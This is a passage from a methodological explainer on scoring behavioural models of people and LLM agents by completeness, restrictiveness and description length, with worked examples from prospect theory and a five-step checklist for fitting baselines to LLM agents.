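All three models are 100 percent complete for an agent that always chooses A. The first model's score is informative because that model would have fitted most other agents badly, whereas the table would have scored 100 percent for any agent.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the method to cumulative prospect theory, the leading model of how people value gambles. One of its parameters describes how the value of money levels off as amounts grow, and two describe how people distort probabilities. The data were the sure amounts that people considered as good as each of 25 gambles. The naive rule, which predicts that people value a gamble at its average payout, had a squared error of 98.32, compared with 63.75 for the theory and 61.87 for table lookup. The theory's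 completeness is therefore (98.32 − 63.75)/(98.32 − 61.87) = 0.95.

They then generated 100 random sets of valuations. Each valuation had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a clearly better gamble could not have a lower value than a worse one. The theory fitted these invented data well too.

| Version of the theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| All three parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
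| Both probability parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Money parameter and one probability parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Money parameter only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, the theory removes 71 percent of the naive rule's error on random data, which means that much of its success with real people comes from flexibility. Dropping the money parameter reduces completeness only a little and makes the theory much more restrictive. The two versions with two parameters also differ in restrictiveness, so counting parameters is not enough to measure it.

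The result depends on which synthetic patterns the researcher considers possible. When Fudenberg and colleagues no longer required better gambles to have higher values, the restrictiveness of the full theory rose from 0.29 to 0.35. For an LLM agent, the patterns should include some that would be strange in a person, such as always preferring the letter X or changing strategy when the prompt gets long. A set based only on human psychology would leave out many of the ways a baseline could be wrong about an LLM.

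A similar small test is to add an input that should not matter and see how often the fitting method identifies it as the main reason. If this happened often, the method would be mistaking noise for reasons. In two versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The regressions identified the irrelevant attribute as the main reason in only 1.6 and 1.1 percent of cases.

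### When an LLM does the fitting

A researcher cannot list every program an LLM might write, so the restrictiveness of an LLM-based search is hard to calculate from its possible results. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) therefore test the whole search procedure in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*. They draw a random rule, give the procedure noise-free examples of that rule, and measure how well the program it returns predicts new cases.

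Their first application again concerned gambles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to write a program that predicts people's valuations. In the Completion version, it wrote the program in a single attempt without running any code. In the Agent version, it could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. The table gives restrictiveness with 100 examples.

| Procedure or model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
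|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Agent | 0.989 | 0.025 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | nearly as high | 0.123 |
| Prospect theory, money parameter and one probability parameter | nearly as high | 0.584 |

Completion and Agent predicted people equally well, but Agent could imitate almost any rule. One reason for this difference is that Completion used a standard economic formula for 92 percent of the synthetic rules, while Agent did so for only 10 percent. On the real data, both used that formula every time. So a search that ends in a simple, familiar formula may still have been able to find very different ones.

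Describing Claude as a data scientist in the prompt also lowered Completion's restrictiveness by 0.145, while completeness stayed about the same. The values for prospect theory differ from those in the 2020 study because the synthetic rules were different, so restrictiveness is comparable only between models tested on the same set of rules.

High restrictiveness can also be a sign of failure. In a second application, Completion predicted the market shares of breakfast cereals. Its restrictiveness was 0.871, but its completeness was −0.802, so it predicted worse than the naive rule. Its restrictiveness was high because it had mostly failed to learn from the examples. Of its 200 programs for the synthetic markets, 167 used fixed or default numbers instead of estimating them from the data, and 32 failed.

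This test would suit the program search in the rock-paper-scissors study, where an LLM also wrote the candidate models. The researchers could run the complete search on synthetic players, including some that ignore their opponent. If the search returned programs with large opponent models for those players, finding such a model in the program fitted to Gemini would be much weaker evidence that Gemini models its opponent.

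### Criticisms and alternatives

Completeness and restrictiveness often disagree about which of two models is better. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, objects that they then give no answer, and proposes a single score called description length. It treats a model as a code for recording the data, and prefers the model with the shortest total record:

description length = −ln(highest likelihood for the observed data) + complexity

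To calculate a model's complexity, the researcher finds the highest likelihood the model could give each possible data set, adds these likelihoods and takes the logarithm of the sum. In the example with 16 rules, "always A or always B" can produce two of the 16 patterns, so its complexity is ln 2. The four-entry table can produce all 16, so its complexity is ln 16. The table scores better only if it makes the observed choices more than eight times as probable as "always A or always B" does.

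Cueva tested the method on simulated data from two theories of risky choice with two parameters each. The first theory's parameters bend the same curve in similar ways, while the second's have different effects, so the second theory can fit many more patterns, including noise in data from the first. When the first theory had generated the data, the Bayesian information criterion identified it in only 48 percent of simulations, because it counts parameters and both theories have two. Cross-validation, which repeatedly scores a model on data left out of the fit, was right in 68 percent, and description length in 99 percent. When the second theory had generated the data, all three methods were right about 99 percent of the time. A flexible model may therefore get a better held-out score than the true one, particularly when data are scarce.

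Description length is harder to use for long runs because a run of 100 choices between two options has about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, far too many to add up. An approximation exists for models with explicit parameters, but it requires estimates that are not close to their limits. In the planet experiment, nearly all the estimates of τ were at their limit, so the approximation could not be trusted. The approximation also requires a formula for the model, whereas the test of LLM procedures only requires running them.

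Einsiedler (2026) objects in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that completeness and restrictiveness both give a theory credit for its best-fitting parameters, although people who hold a theory usually also have a view about which parameter values are plausible. Einsiedler therefore takes the values from earlier research and fits nothing to the data used for scoring. On people's valuations of gambles, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness, expected utility, a simpler theory, kept 85 percent, and disappointment aversion kept only 3 percent. The 85 percent may be a share of a low score, since the version of expected utility with only the money parameter had a completeness of 0.18 in the 2020 study.

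A learning rate estimated for DeepSeek in one bandit task should help to predict its choices in another. This is a demanding but useful standard for LLM agents. If every new task or prompt needs new values, the fitted model may still summarize each data set well, but its parameters are not stable traits of the agent. There may not yet be enough comparable estimates to apply this standard, because studies of LLM agents define parameters such as the learning rate differently.

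### A checking procedure

A researcher who has fitted a baseline to an LLM agent can check the match in five steps.

1. **Include a baseline that ignores feedback.** This catches the mistake of crediting an agent with learning when it merely has a favourite option or a habit. DeepSeek chose the better planet 95 percent of the time, so "always X" was wrong only 5 percent of the time. Suppose a learning model is wrong 4 percent of the time and the best possible predictor 3 percent. Compared with guessing, the learning model's completeness is 46/47 = 0.98. Compared with "always X", it is 1/2 = 0.5.

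2. **Hold out whole runs.** This catches models that have memorized particular runs. If an agent settles on a different planet in each run, a model with a separate preference for every run can predict the missing rounds of a run it has seen, but not the choices in a new one. In the cereal study, Fudenberg and colleagues similarly kept both markets from the same city together when they divided the data. A researcher who uses the held-out runs to choose between models needs a further set of runs for the final score.

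3. **Measure the noise ceiling.** This catches two opposite errors: blaming the baseline for the agent's own randomness, and accepting a decent score when a much better one is possible. The researcher picks histories from the held-out runs and asks the agent again several times from each, with the same prompt, harness and temperature. If the baseline is far below the ceiling, the histories with consistent answers that it gets wrong are the best place to look for a missing rule.

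4. **Simulate from the fitted model.** This catches models that predict well only because the agent's real history keeps correcting them. After testing parameter and model recovery, the researcher makes a rollout comparison, using measures such as the number of switches or the time it takes to react to a change.

5. **Predict behaviour under a changed prompt or task.** This catches rules that hold only in the original conditions, and it can separate different rules that give the same totals there. The researcher keeps the fitted values, writes down the prediction and only then runs the agent. The best changes are those for which the rival baselines disagree. If Y becomes the better planet from the first round, a fixed preference for X predicts that the agent will stay with X, while a learning model predicts that it will usually end up on Y. To find out whether the agent computes the values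 in the learning model, the researcher would also have to intervene on its internal representations.
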